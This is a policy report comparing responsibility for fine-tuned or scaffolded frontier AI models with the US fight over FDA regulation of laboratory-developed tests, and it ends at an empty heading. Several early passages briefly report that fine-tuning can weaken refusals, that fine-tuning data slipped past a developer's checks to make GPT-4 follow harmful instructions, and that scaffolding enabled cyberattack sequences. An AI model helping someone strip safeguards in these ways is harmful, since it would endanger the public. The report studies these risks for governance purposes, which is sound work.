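# Responsibility for the safety of modified frontier models, and the precedent of laboratory-developed tests

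## Modified AI models, laboratory-developed tests and the question they share

Responsibility for modified AI models is the legal and policy problem of who must keep a model safe after someone other than its builder has changed it. A company trains a model, tests it for dangerous behaviour and releases it. A second organisation alters the model, and the altered version then gives advice that injures someone, or helps an attacker with a task the original would have refused. The builder tested only the original, and the organisation that altered it may not have known what the builder tested for. Which of them should have prevented the harm, and what would each have needed in order to do so?

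The problem matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A great many organisations can afford to modify one, compared with the few that can afford to train one. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, report that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to about 18,000 by the end of that year. They also report that Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified copies of others. These figures give only a rough idea of the number of modifiers, since some clients use a model without modifying it.

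The original developer is the organisation that first trained the model. A modifier is whoever alters it afterwards (Williams and colleagues write "downstream developer"), and a deployer is whoever puts it to use, altered or not. Lawmakers have so far concentrated on original developers, who are few and well funded. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests only in a footnote that policymakers may want different duties for the original developer and for an organisation that later modifies the model.

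### How people change a finished model

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. In training, a computer runs the model on a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the model can write, translate and program. The developer then trains it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

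Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a new, smaller dataset, which changes the weights again. The model's safety behaviour depends on the same weights as everything else it does. A firm that fine-tunes a model on insurance claims intends to change how the model writes about claims, but nothing in the basic procedure confines the change to that subject. Researchers have found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

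One way to fine-tune a model is to pay its original developer for the service. As *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes it, the developer keeps the weights and runs the training on its own machines, using data that the customer cleans and supplies. The developer charges by the volume of data and then again for use of the resulting model. It can therefore inspect the data, test the altered model, filter its inputs and outputs, and switch it off. But it usually has little idea how much a wrong answer would harm the customer's patients or clients. The customer knows that, but cannot examine the model's internals and only partly knows how the developer made it. Inspection also doesn't catch everything. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used such a service to make OpenAI's GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, with training data that got past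 the checks.

This route is narrowing, at least at OpenAI. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new jobs either. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model, which it will do for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. The developer keeps a great deal of control in this arrangement, since it can end every tuned version of a model on a single day.

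Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and train it further on their own computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so modifiers are no longer limited to weak models. After the download, the original developer has no built-in way to see the new data, the altered model or the people using it. Filters that screen requests and answers do not help much, because they are separate programs that anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. The developer still decides what goes into the weights before release and sets the licence terms. Some researchers hope to encrypt the weights so that only the holder of a key can modify them, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) classes such methods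 as early-stage and technically demanding.

Williams and colleagues think the modifier of an open-weight model may be better placed than a customer of a paid service to find and repair the damage it causes, because it can examine, test and retrain the model at will. But it lacks the model's history. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the documents published alongside open models contain too little information for modifiers. Under its proposed template, the modifier would re-test safety after any fine-tuning, however minor, and mark which of the earlier safety statements still hold. Often there is also more than one modifier, and the original developer may be several steps removed from the latest one. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which examines fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, describes organisations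 that take a model someone else has already tuned, with an incomplete account of how the supplier did it, and may deploy it without repeating the original safety training.

Other modifications do not change the model's weights. A modifier can write standing instructions that precede every user's question, connect the model to a search engine or a database, or run it inside a program, called scaffolding, that splits a job into steps and passes the result of each step to the next. These additions can matter as much as retraining. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built scaffolding that let existing models complete complex cyberattack sequences they had previously failed to complete. Williams and colleagues also cite work by Davidson and others on improvements made after training, including scaffolding and fine-tuning. Most of these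 improvements raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) would have.

If a model with added tools runs on the original developer's servers, the developer can see the text that passes in and out and can block some of it, but cannot see what the tools then do or who acts on the answer. If the model runs on the modifier's machines, the developer sees none of this. The modifier chooses the instructions and databases, decides which actions need a person's approval, and is the only party that can see the whole system.

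### How a laboratory changes a test kit

People in American medicine have argued for decades about a similar division of knowledge and control. A laboratory-developed test (LDT) is a diagnostic test that a single clinical laboratory designs, makes and uses, whereas a test kit is a packaged product that a manufacturer sells to many laboratories. A laboratory can also buy a kit and change it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, counted the result as an LDT. The definition in FDA's *Phaseout Policy and Enforcement Discretion Policies* includes a laboratory's modified version of a test that the agency has already authorised.

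Tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea show how this happens. The best kits detect the bacteria's genetic material, and until May 2019 the FDA had cleared them only for urine, vaginal and cervical samples. *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* (Van Der Pol, Chernesky and colleagues, 2022) reports that among men who have sex with men, testing the throat and rectum as well as the urethra often found up to twice as many infections as testing the urethra alone. In 2009 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, recommended yearly screening at both sites for these men and judged genetic tests the best method, although the FDA had cleared no such kit for either site.

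So laboratories ran throat and rectal swabs on kits made for other samples. They first had to show in-house that the test worked on the new sample type, and many large commercial laboratories did, according to the literature review *Extragenital Infections Caused by Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae*. Smaller laboratories often could not. Van Der Pol and colleagues write that this testing spread slowly partly because too few laboratories had the resources for rigorous validation.

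The checking mattered because the throat is home to many other bacteria, including relatives of the one that causes gonorrhoea, and the review suggests that they may interfere with detection. When Van Der Pol and colleagues compared three commercial kits on samples from 2,390 people, the kits detected between 74 and 100 per cent of throat gonorrhoea infections. False positives were rare with all three. A laboratory that changed the swab without checking could have missed about a quarter of these infections or none, depending on its kit, and could not have known which.

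The FDA considered the test that missed those infections to be a new one made by the laboratory, not the one the kit's maker had sold. *Definitions and General Oversight*, the agency's guidance for its 2024 rule on LDTs, states that a laboratory that changes the intended use or operating principles of another company's test is the manufacturer of a new test.

That answer reflects a split between two federal agencies. The FDA regulates tests as products, covering their safety, effectiveness, and quality of design and manufacture. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates laboratories under a 1988 statute known as CLIA, by setting quality standards for their work. A test that a laboratory has altered in principle falls under both. However, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025) explains, the FDA long claimed power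 over LDTs but chose not to use it, a policy called enforcement discretion, while some laboratories argued that their tests were clinical services, not products. Most LDTs therefore reached patients without FDA review, and CMS did not make up for its absence. In *Americans Deserve Accurate and Reliable Diagnostic Tests, Wherever They Are Made*, a joint statement by officials of the two agencies, Shuren and Hughes (2024) wrote that CMS lacks the expertise to assure that tests work. They had reason to stress this because they were arguing for the FDA's new rule, but they were also admitting a weakness in one of their own agencies. A federal court struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that LDTs are not devices under the statute the FDA enforces.

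### What the two cases have in common, and what they do not

In both fields a company makes a general product, and someone closer to its use adapts it to a need the company did not serve. The kit's maker understands its chemistry, while the laboratory understands its patients and samples. Similarly, an AI developer knows how it trained its model and what it tested, while a hospital or bank knows what a good answer looks like in its own work. Williams and colleagues apply the phrase "distributed responsibility" to AI because the modifier may not realise that it has damaged a safeguard, and the original developer cannot foresee every change that others will make. The comparison also suggests why a simple ban on modification would be a poor answer, since for ten years the altered kits were the practical way to follow the government's own screening advice.

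The differences are large, though. A laboratory needs a certificate under the CLIA programme before it may accept human samples, so the government knows who the laboratories are and can inspect them. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without obtaining a general licence or registering. Some of those people mean harm, whereas it seems unlikely that a laboratory would alter a gonorrhoea kit to make it dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects many users to lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but it treats highly motivated malicious actors as a real concern.

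Modified models are also easier to copy than LDTs. The FDA defines an LDT as a test designed, made and used within a single laboratory, and each run uses up materials that someone has to keep supplying. A modifier can post altered weights online in an afternoon, and others can then copy them any number of times, alter them again, and keep them even if the modifier takes the original down. An inspector can find a bad LDT at the one laboratory whose patients it harms, but can't find every copy of a bad model.

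The evidence of harm also differs. Shuren and Hughes pointed to LDTs that might have led to wrong treatment for heart disease and cancer. Williams and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that verifiable cases of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because injuries are difficult to trace to a modification.

### A hospital network as a worked example

In this hypothetical case, a hospital network wants software that drafts advice for its clinicians, such as likely diagnoses, doses and follow-up tests. It chooses a frontier model with open weights so that patient records can stay on its own servers. The model has 100 billion active parameters (the weights used to produce each token), and its original developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens of text.

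The network becomes the model's modifier as well as its deployer when it fine-tunes the model on 200 million tokens of its own records, mostly notes and discharge letters. The original training data was 150,000 times larger. Each token takes roughly the same computation in both cases, so a single pass through the records uses about 1/150,000 of the original training compute.

Before release, the original developer had tested whether the model would assist with weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it warned users about dangerous medical advice. The network's doctors try the altered model on past cases and find the drafts accurate and well written, but nobody repeats the developer's tests. Months later, a draft recommends a standard dose of a drug for a patient whose kidneys are failing, a clinician approves it, and the patient is badly hurt. The unaltered model would have included a warning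 if given the same notes.

In a variant of the case, the network sends its records, suitably protected, to the original developer's paid fine-tuning service. The training data and the modified model are then on the developer's machines, and the developer could rerun its own tests before any clinician uses the model.

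## How the United States fought over laboratory-developed tests, 1976 to 2024

The FDA and American laboratories first argued openly about LDTs in 1992. They disagreed over the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, in which Congress gave the FDA power to regulate medical devices according to their risk. Manufacturers had to register with the agency, report injuries and follow rules on manufacturing quality. For many devices, they also needed the agency's permission before selling, a step known as premarket review. Congress defined a device broadly, as an instrument, apparatus, machine, "in vitro reagent" (a chemical for testing samples outside the body) or similar article intended for diagnosis or treatment. The definition does not mention laboratories or exempt devices that they make for themselves.

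The FDA enforced none of this for most LDTs. *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the rule with which the agency tried to change that, gives the reasons. In the 1970s laboratories mostly made these tests in small numbers for patients nearby. Specialist staff ran them by hand, with components that manufacturers could lawfully sell for clinical use, and the doctors who read the results tended to work in the same institution and know the patient. The agency wrote that its restraint had developed "as a matter of practice", which suggests that it never formally decided to leave laboratories alone.

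Lawyers still dispute whether the FDA claimed any power over LDTs in those years. In *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), a brief defending the 2024 rule, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that it did. In 1973 the FDA had defined diagnostic products to include whole test "systems". In 1977 it exempted laboratories from registering as manufacturers if they mainly provided a service with devices that others had made. The department reasoned that the FDA would not have needed to exempt them if laboratories could never be manufacturers. A federal judge disagreed in 2025. According to Papagiannopoulos's commentary on the case, *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the judge found that the agency had claimed no authority over laboratory testing services before 1992. The early regulations allow the department's reading, but they did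 not clearly state that a laboratory's own tests needed approval.

When Congress passed CLIA in 1988, it set new requirements for laboratories, such as qualified directors and repeated checks of accuracy, but did not explain how they related to the 1976 law. The regulations that followed in 1992 included quality-control rules for tests that the FDA had not approved and for approved tests that a laboratory had modified. Laboratories took these rules as proof that they could lawfully run such tests without seeking FDA approval. Decades later, the Justice Department replied that the 1976 law itself exempts some devices from premarket review, so a test can lack approval and still be a device.

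### One paragraph in 1992

The open dispute began in August 1992, when the FDA circulated a draft guide for enforcement staff, *Commercialization of Unapproved In Vitro Diagnostic Devices Labeled for Research and Investigation*. It mostly concerned manufacturers that labelled unapproved kits as research products and then sold them for use on patients. But in one paragraph the FDA wrote that "home brew" tests, which laboratories were making "either from products already on the market, or from components", had to meet the same requirements as any other unapproved device. The words "products already on the market" cover altered kits, so a laboratory that ran throat swabs on a kit cleared only for urine would have faced the same requirements as one that had invented a test from scratch.

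The agency did not define "home brew" or give a reason for the policy. It offered a grace period of up to 30 months for a list of unapproved products that doctors had come to depend on, including some for cancer, while manufacturers gathered evidence. Home brew tests as a group received no grace period. Recipients of the draft had 28 days to comment.

Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, a law firm that represented laboratories, replied in October. Its *Citizen Petition* (1992) contains most of the arguments that laboratories would use for the next three decades. The firm argued that a test run inside a laboratory is a service and not a device. It said that approval is required only when a test enters commercial distribution, and that a laboratory's own test never does because the laboratory does not ship it to anyone. It added that CLIA already protected patients. Even if the FDA had the power it claimed,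 the firm argued, it could not make so large a change through a staff guide and would first have to propose a formal rule and consider public comments. The firm also wrote that laboratories had been making their own tests for decades, and that it knew of no case in which the FDA had told a laboratory to submit one for approval.

The firm also argued that adding every in-house test to the FDA's workload would delay the review of kits that patients were waiting for. The government already expected CLIA to bring the FDA between 3,000 and 9,000 extra applications, mostly within two years, on top of about 1,000 in a normal year.

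One of the petition's legal arguments came from the FDA itself. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, a case about lethal injections, the agency had maintained that its statute did not cover drugs that someone lawfully obtained and then used for another purpose. Hyman, Phelps & McNamara argued that, by the same reasoning, the statute did not cover a laboratory that lawfully buys materials and uses them in its own test. The Supreme Court decided the case on a different ground in 1985. In 2024 the FDA cited that decision as authority for choosing when to enforce the law, to help explain why it had not used its power over laboratories.

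At first, the FDA kept its claim over tests that laboratories "develop or modify" in a revised draft of its guide in October 1992, the trade publication Medtech Insight reported. The FDA also agreed to work out a joint scheme with the Health Care Financing Administration, as CMS was then called. CLIA inspectors would have checked laboratories for compliance with the home brew policy during their ordinary visits, so the FDA would not have needed to build its own inspection force. But the FDA never finalised the guide, and according to Papagiannopoulos it assured laboratories that it did not intend to use its authority over home brew tests routinely. In January 1996, the trade publication MD+DI (1996) quoted an FDA official as saying that the next version would leave out home brew tests.

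### Regulating the ingredients

The FDA then took a narrower approach and regulated analyte specific reagents, the chemicals that laboratories buy to build their own tests. Each reagent detects or measures one substance in a sample. The agency proposed the rule in *Medical Devices; Classification/Reclassification; Restricted Devices; Analyte Specific Reagents* (1996) and issued a final rule under the same title (1997). It sorted the reagents by risk and, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, used its power over "restricted devices" to limit how suppliers could sell them and how laboratories could use them. It did not actively regulate the tests that laboratories made from them.

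An equivalent rule for AI would place conditions on releasing a model but not on fine-tuning it. Such a rule appeals to regulators because suppliers are fewer and easier to find than their customers. The weakness of regulating only the ingredients, as the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out in its brief, is that patients rely on the result of the whole test, and good ingredients do not guarantee a good result. The department called it "bizarre" to suppose that Congress had let the FDA oversee the parts of a test but not the test itself, although the FDA had chosen to keep to much the same arrangement for 27 years.

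The FDA took care to keep its legal position on record. It wrote in the introduction to the 1997 rule that laboratories developing in-house tests were "acting as manufacturers of medical devices". In 1998 it rejected a petition arguing that in-house tests were not devices, and in 2000 it repeated its claim. After each statement, most laboratories went on as before.

### From the hospital bench to the national market

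Meanwhile, by the time of the 2024 rule, many LDTs had come to rely on complex instruments and on software to produce and interpret results, as the FDA described it. Papagiannopoulos lists high-throughput genetic sequencing, which reads large amounts of DNA quickly, among the technologies. Large companies advertised tests nationwide and ran specimens from around the country in one central laboratory. Doctors used the results to choose cancer treatments, screen healthy people for common diseases and predict who would fall ill. Laboratories also built more of their tests with parts that nobody could legally market for clinical use.

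The definition of an LDT required the work to be done within a single laboratory, which suited the small local tests of 1976. By 2024, a laboratory could meet that definition while serving the whole country. Some companies divided the work among several laboratories and still offered their tests as LDTs, even though the tests didn't meet the definition. The FDA estimated that 1,181 laboratories were offering about 79,000 tests and would add about 10,000 a year.

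Much of this growth was good for patients. Papagiannopoulos gives the example of testing for BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Laboratories developed the testing, and it later became part of standard care. The FDA did not deny these benefits. It argued that it had stopped enforcing the law for one kind of test and was now applying the same leniency to another.

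The FDA first acted on that argument in 2006, when it issued a draft guidance on tests that combine several measurements into a single score for the patient. The draft covered only tests whose result the user, usually a doctor, could not work out or verify independently. These were the tests for which a professional's judgement, one of the original reasons for leniency, offered the least protection. The FDA never finalised that guidance either, and at a public meeting in July 2010 it announced that it would reconsider its policy for all LDTs.

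By then, members of Congress were proposing incompatible answers. A 2007 bill would have classified LDTs as devices with their own rules. A 2011 bill would have removed them from the definition of a device and made CMS responsible for approving them. Neither became law. In 2012 Congress required the FDA to give it 60 days' notice before issuing any guidance on LDTs. The Justice Department later treated this as a sign that Congress thought the FDA had the power to regulate LDTs, though legislators might equally ask for notice because they distrust an agency's plans.

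The FDA gave that notice in July 2014 and published its draft in October. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the agency would have divided LDTs by risk. Some would have stayed exempt. For others, laboratories would only have had to notify the FDA and report harmful events. The riskiest would also have needed premarket review and controls on how laboratories designed and made them. Laboratories would have had nine years to adjust.

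In 2016 the House Appropriations Committee, which helps set the FDA's budget, told the agency to "suspend further efforts to finalize" the guidance and to work with Congress on a new law. The committee did not deny the FDA's authority, but the agency announced a delay that November and published a discussion paper in January 2017 instead of a final policy. The paper outlined a narrower scheme for new and significantly modified tests of high or moderate risk. Most tests already on the market would have been exempt, with the FDA intervening only where public health required it.

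### The 2020 memo and the two bills

The next challenge came from inside the government in 2020, when lawyers at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, wrote a memo questioning whether LDTs were devices. The memo, quoted by Papagiannopoulos, described LDTs as "clinical laboratory services" and not "goods or commodities", much as the laboratories' lawyers had argued in 1992.

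In August 2020, HHS announced that the FDA could not require premarket review of LDTs, including COVID-19 tests, without first going through formal rulemaking. Until then the FDA had been lenient except in declared emergencies, when laboratories needed emergency authorisation, although many had not realised this. HHS withdrew the policy in November 2021, under a new administration, so laboratories had heard contradictory accounts of their legal position from the same department within fifteen months. The Justice Department later dismissed HHS's 2020 memo as the view of a single official.

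Two bills from 2020 would have settled the matter in opposite ways. VITAL would have treated LDTs as professional services, regulated by CMS through CLIA and expressly outside the FDA's authority. VALID would have created a new legal category, "in vitro clinical tests", separate from drugs and devices, with its own rules under the FDA. Its supporters in effect accepted that rules written for manufactured devices might fit laboratories badly, but insisted that the FDA should still review the tests.

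VALID came closest to passing in 2022, when Congress was renewing the law that lets the FDA collect fees from the companies it regulates. The FDA needs these fees to pay for reviews, so Congress is under pressure to renew them on time, and legislators often try to attach other measures to the renewal. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress left the provisions on in vitro clinical tests out of the final law, and that observers linked the omission to the FDA's decision to write its own rule.

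Laboratories later argued that Congress had repeatedly refused to give the FDA the power to regulate LDTs. The Justice Department answered that each failed bill would have created a new scheme, while the FDA's rule only applied the existing one. That answer is reasonable, and the laboratories' argument has another weakness. Congress also rejected VITAL, which would have forbidden the FDA to regulate LDTs, so a more cautious reading of VALID's failure is that Congress could not agree, not that it opposed regulation.

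### The rule of May 2024

The FDA proposed its rule in October 2023 and published the final version on 6 May 2024. The rule made a small change to the regulations, adding the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the existing statement that in vitro diagnostic products are devices. Most of the substance was in an accompanying policy for ending enforcement discretion over four years.

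| From | What the FDA would expect of laboratories |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reports of harmful events, corrections and removals; complaint files |
| May 2026 | Registration and listing of tests; labelling; rules for investigational use |
| May 2027 | Other quality rules, including controls on design |
| November 2027 | Premarket review of high-risk tests |
| May 2028 | Premarket review of moderate- and low-risk tests that require it |

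The FDA then made large exceptions. The most important was for tests that laboratories were already selling when it issued the rule. These tests would not need premarket review or most of the quality controls, but laboratories would still have to register them, label them and report problems. A test would lose the exemption if the laboratory changed its purpose or how it worked, added significantly different technology, or worsened its performance or safety. The FDA cited adding artificial intelligence to a test's algorithm as an example of such technology. It would also consider changes together, so a laboratory could not keep the exemption by transforming a test in small steps.

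Tests approved by New York State would also avoid premarket review. New York already required laboratories to submit evidence for most of the riskier tests before using them on specimens from the state. It had told the FDA that it could not approve more than half of the applications as first submitted. The exemption applied only to the version of a test that New York had approved, and the FDA knew that some laboratories ran one version for New Yorkers and another for everyone else.

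The exception for unmet needs was narrower. It covered tests that a healthcare system's laboratory made for the system's own patients when no FDA-authorised test met their needs, for instance because the authorised kit was only for adults and the patient was a child. A cheaper or more accurate test did not qualify if the authorised one was good enough. The FDA reasoned that doctors and laboratory staff under the same corporate owner would discuss odd results and share liability for mistakes. The exception would end once the agency authorised a suitable test from anyone.

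Finally, the FDA would still not enforce any requirements for what it called "1976-Type LDTs", the kind of test that had justified its original policy. As in the 1970s, specialist staff ran these tests by hand with components sold lawfully for clinical use. The agency made similar allowances for some transplant tests, forensic tests and tests within the military and veterans' health systems.

These exceptions were a policy that the FDA could revise. The agency stated that an exempt test without the required authorisation still broke the law, and that it could act against such a test at any time.

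### What the years of restraint had done

By then the FDA could not enforce its rules on every laboratory-developed test (LDT) without hurting patients. It acknowledged that doctors track some conditions, such as thyroid disease, by comparing results over time, and that a different laboratory's test may give results they cannot compare. Transplant patients need regular measurements of their anti-rejection drugs. Laboratories and clinics had also signed contracts and made investments on the assumption that the FDA would leave LDTs alone. The agency concluded that if it required premarket review for every existing test, many laboratories would withdraw even good ones.

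The main practical drawback of the FDA's long restraint seems to be that tests already in use became harder to regulate. In 1992 the agency proposed treating all home brew tests as unapproved devices, apparently with little thought for what would happen to them. In 2014 it offered laboratories nine years to comply, and in 2017 it suggested exempting most existing tests. Its 2023 proposal had no general exemption for existing tests, but the agency added one after reading the public comments. It set the cut-off at the date of the final rule rather than the proposal, because patients might have begun to rely on new tests in the seven months between. The exemption was sensible, but it let tests that had caused the FDA's concern stay in use without the review that might have found their faults.

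The FDA's restraint also gave the laboratories better arguments. In 1992 they could point to sixteen years in which the FDA had not asked them to submit their tests, and by 2024 to almost half a century. The Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, also cited the rule's exceptions, arguing that if the FDA had to excuse so many tests from its reading of the law, it should have reconsidered that reading. The FDA's repeated claims of authority since 1992 partly answered these arguments by showing that the laboratories had been warned, though the laboratories could reply that the warnings had led to little. AI regulators could face the same difficulty if they announce duties for modifiers but leave them unenforced while hospitals and banks build their work around fine-tuned models.

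The American Clinical Laboratory Association, whose members include the testing companies Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued on 29 May 2024, 23 days after the FDA published its rule.

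## Why the court struck down the FDA rule, and what it means for regulating AI modifiers

On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas, ruled that the FDA had no power to regulate LDTs as medical devices. The case, *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*, combined that association's lawsuit with a similar one by the Association for Molecular Pathology. Nobody disputed that Congress had given the FDA power over devices, but the parties disagreed about whether a laboratory that designs a test, runs it on patients' samples and sells only the results has made a device or provided a service. Much the same question arises when an organisation fine-tunes a model for its own use.

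According to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025), the judge began his opinion by adopting the laboratories' own description of their tests as intangible "test services", which made several later steps in his reasoning easier.

### Reading the statute without deference

For forty years, under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even on the scope of the agency's own power. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, less than two months after the FDA published its rule. Judges must now decide the best meaning of a statute themselves. They may still consider an agency's view, especially if it dates from around the time of the statute and hasn't changed since. The U.S. Department of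 Justice told Judge Jordan that the FDA's view met that description. He disagreed because he found no claim by the FDA to authority over laboratory-developed tests before 1992.

Lawyers disagree about how much *Loper Bright* mattered. Papagiannopoulos thinks the FDA's reading might have survived under *Chevron*. Bradley, Deschauer and Ballingrud (2025), in *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule*, doubt it, because even then courts never deferred to an agency when the statute was clear, and Judge Jordan found this one clear. They describe his opinion fairly, but the Justice Department also called the statute unambiguous while reading it the opposite way, so a judge applying *Chevron* could easily have found it ambiguous and deferred. Anyone drafting an AI law now should assume that no court will defer to the agency on the limits of its power.

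### What counts as a device

The statute's list of devices includes an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant, in vitro reagent" and any "other similar or related article". Judge Jordan concluded that every item on the list is a physical thing, relying partly on two canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading statutes. The first is that a word takes its meaning from the words around it, so "apparatus" and "contrivance", which might otherwise cover almost any arrangement, must mean physical objects like the machines and implants listed beside them. The second is that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as those before it, so "article" could not include a professional service.

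The Justice Department did not accept that a device has to be physical, but it told the judge that he need not decide the point because the rule did not depend on the FDA's power over intangible devices, such as software. It argued that the rule covered laboratories' tests because they consist of chemicals, instruments and other objects that work together to produce a result, and objects remain physical when used together. The department quoted dictionaries that define an apparatus as a set of equipment for a particular purpose. It also cited a 1975 Senate report stating that the new definition of a device would "specifically include" in vitro diagnostic products, which the FDA had already defined to include test systems.

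The judge's reading of the list is probably the strongest part of the ruling, but it doesn't settle the case, because a laboratory's test uses physical items even if every device must be physical. The difficult question is whether a collection of bought items becomes a new device when a laboratory works out how to use them together.

### A kit or a collection of tools

The FDA called such a collection an "IVD test system" (IVD stands for in vitro diagnostic). Judge Jordan rejected the term because he thought it confused a set of articles that a company packages and sells, such as a COVID-19 test kit, with tools that laboratory staff use "in transient relationships to each other". He also reasoned that an agency could not expand its powers by inventing a term and defining it broadly.

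He gave two examples. A radiologist uses a device, the X-ray machine, but reading the X-ray is a service. A heart surgeon uses instruments and sutures, but the operation is not a device. He reasoned that if using several tools together counted as manufacturing a device, the FDA could regulate nearly every medical procedure.

The Justice Department's best answer was to separate designing a test from performing it. A laboratory designs a test once, when it chooses the chemicals, writes the instructions and sets the level at which a result counts as positive. Its staff then perform the test as often as doctors order it. On this view, the laboratory has finished manufacturing the device before the first patient's sample arrives. The FDA's regulations had long treated whoever sets a device's specifications as its manufacturer, even if another company assembles it.

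This answer fits the altered gonorrhoea kits well. A laboratory decides once that a kit made for urine also works on throat swabs, and after that its technicians follow the instructions. If the decision was wrong, the technicians' skill will not correct it. A radiologist, by contrast, exercises judgement on every image. But the judge's worry about where the FDA's power would end is reasonable, since many operations also follow a written protocol and use a standard tray of instruments. The department's distinction would exclude operations mainly because they do not produce a test result.

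Two other provisions helped the FDA. The statute exempts licensed practitioners from registering with the agency when they manufacture devices "solely for use" in their own practice. Congress evidently thought that someone could manufacture a device without selling it, so keeping a device in-house does not by itself make it a service. Congress had also set special Medicare payment terms for tests that are offered only by the laboratory that developed them and that the FDA has cleared or approved. The department argued that this made no sense if such tests lay outside the FDA's power. That is a good argument, but the provision shows only that Congress expected some laboratories to have FDA clearance, not that the agency could force all of them to seek it.

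### CLIA as Congress's other answer

Judge Jordan also concluded that Congress, which legislated on devices in 1938 and 1976 and on laboratories in 1967 and 1988, never indicated that the two sets of laws overlapped. A House report on the 1988 bill, which became CLIA, described the existing regulation of laboratories without mentioning the FDA and referred to creating a "unified regulatory mechanism". The judge wrote that CLIA would be "largely, if not entirely, pointless" if the FDA already had power over laboratories' tests by then.

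The Justice Department replied that CLIA governs how well laboratories perform tests, while device law governs their design. A CLIA inspector would ask whether a test measures a protein accurately in that laboratory, and the FDA would also ask whether the protein has anything to do with the disease. The department cited *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which courts presume that two statutes can work side by side, and anyone who argues that one displaces the other carries a heavy burden.

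This seems the weakest step in the ruling. CLIA applies to every clinical laboratory, including those that run only FDA-reviewed kits, so it would have been useful in 1988 even if the FDA had been reviewing every LDT. The House report is some evidence of what Congress wanted, but the phrase about a unified mechanism is not in the statute, and Congress could have been silent about the FDA because it saw no conflict.

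AI modifiers in regulated industries could make the same argument. A hospital could say that the legislature had already put it under health regulators, and a bank could say the same about banking supervisors. The government could give a similar reply, since a bank examiner who checks how staff use a model is not checking how fine-tuning changed what the model refuses to do. After this case, a legislature would be wise to write that distinction into the statute rather than leave it for government lawyers to argue.

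### A profession in breach of the law

Breaking the device laws can be a crime. Judge Jordan wrote that if LDTs had been devices since 1976, "tens of thousands of professionals" had been openly breaking the law for decades, protected only by the FDA's enforcement discretion. He thought it implausible that Congress intended this. The laboratories also asked him to apply the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. He declined because he saw no serious ambiguity, but he still counted the criminal consequences against the FDA's reading.

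This argument concerns the FDA's conduct more than the words of the statute, whose meaning in 1976 could not depend on how many people the agency would later choose not to prosecute. But it is easy to see why it troubled a judge, because the FDA itself had insisted that even the tests it planned to leave alone were unlawful without authorisation. An unenforced law against fine-tuning a model without filing a report would soon put many thousands of modifiers in the same position as the laboratories offering those tests.

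### The end of the rule

The Justice Department asked the judge to limit any remedy to the organisations that had sued and their members. Instead he vacated the rule, which cancelled it for every laboratory in the country. Vacatur is the normal remedy for an unlawful rule under the precedents that bind federal courts in Texas, and he thought it impractical to draft an order covering only the organisations' many and varied members. He returned the matter to the FDA for further action consistent with his decision. He refused to leave the rule in force while the agency tried to justify it, because Congress had not given the FDA the power to make the rule and a better explanation would not change that.

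The court ruled five weeks before the rule's first deadline, which never took effect. The government did not appeal within the 60 days allowed, and on 19 September 2025 the FDA published a rule deleting the ten words it had added to its regulations in 2024. Under the ruling, the FDA has no power over these tests. The American Hospital Association therefore understated the change when it welcomed "the return to enforcement discretion", which implies that the agency still has a power it is choosing not to use. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the practical effect is to remove most if not all LDTs from FDA regulation.

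Papagiannopoulos considers the FDA's path closed unless Congress acts. That is probably right in practice, but the ruling came from one trial judge. No appeals court has reviewed it, and judges elsewhere do not have to follow its reasoning. A future administration could write a new rule and hope for a different judge, though the laboratories would try to sue in Texas again.

The FDA also still regulates much of what laboratories buy. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) explains that the agency can still regulate the sale of physical inputs, such as reagents, even where it may not regulate the test a laboratory makes from them. So American law has gone back to roughly the arrangement of 1997, except that the FDA can no longer threaten to go further.

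### What the judge did not decide

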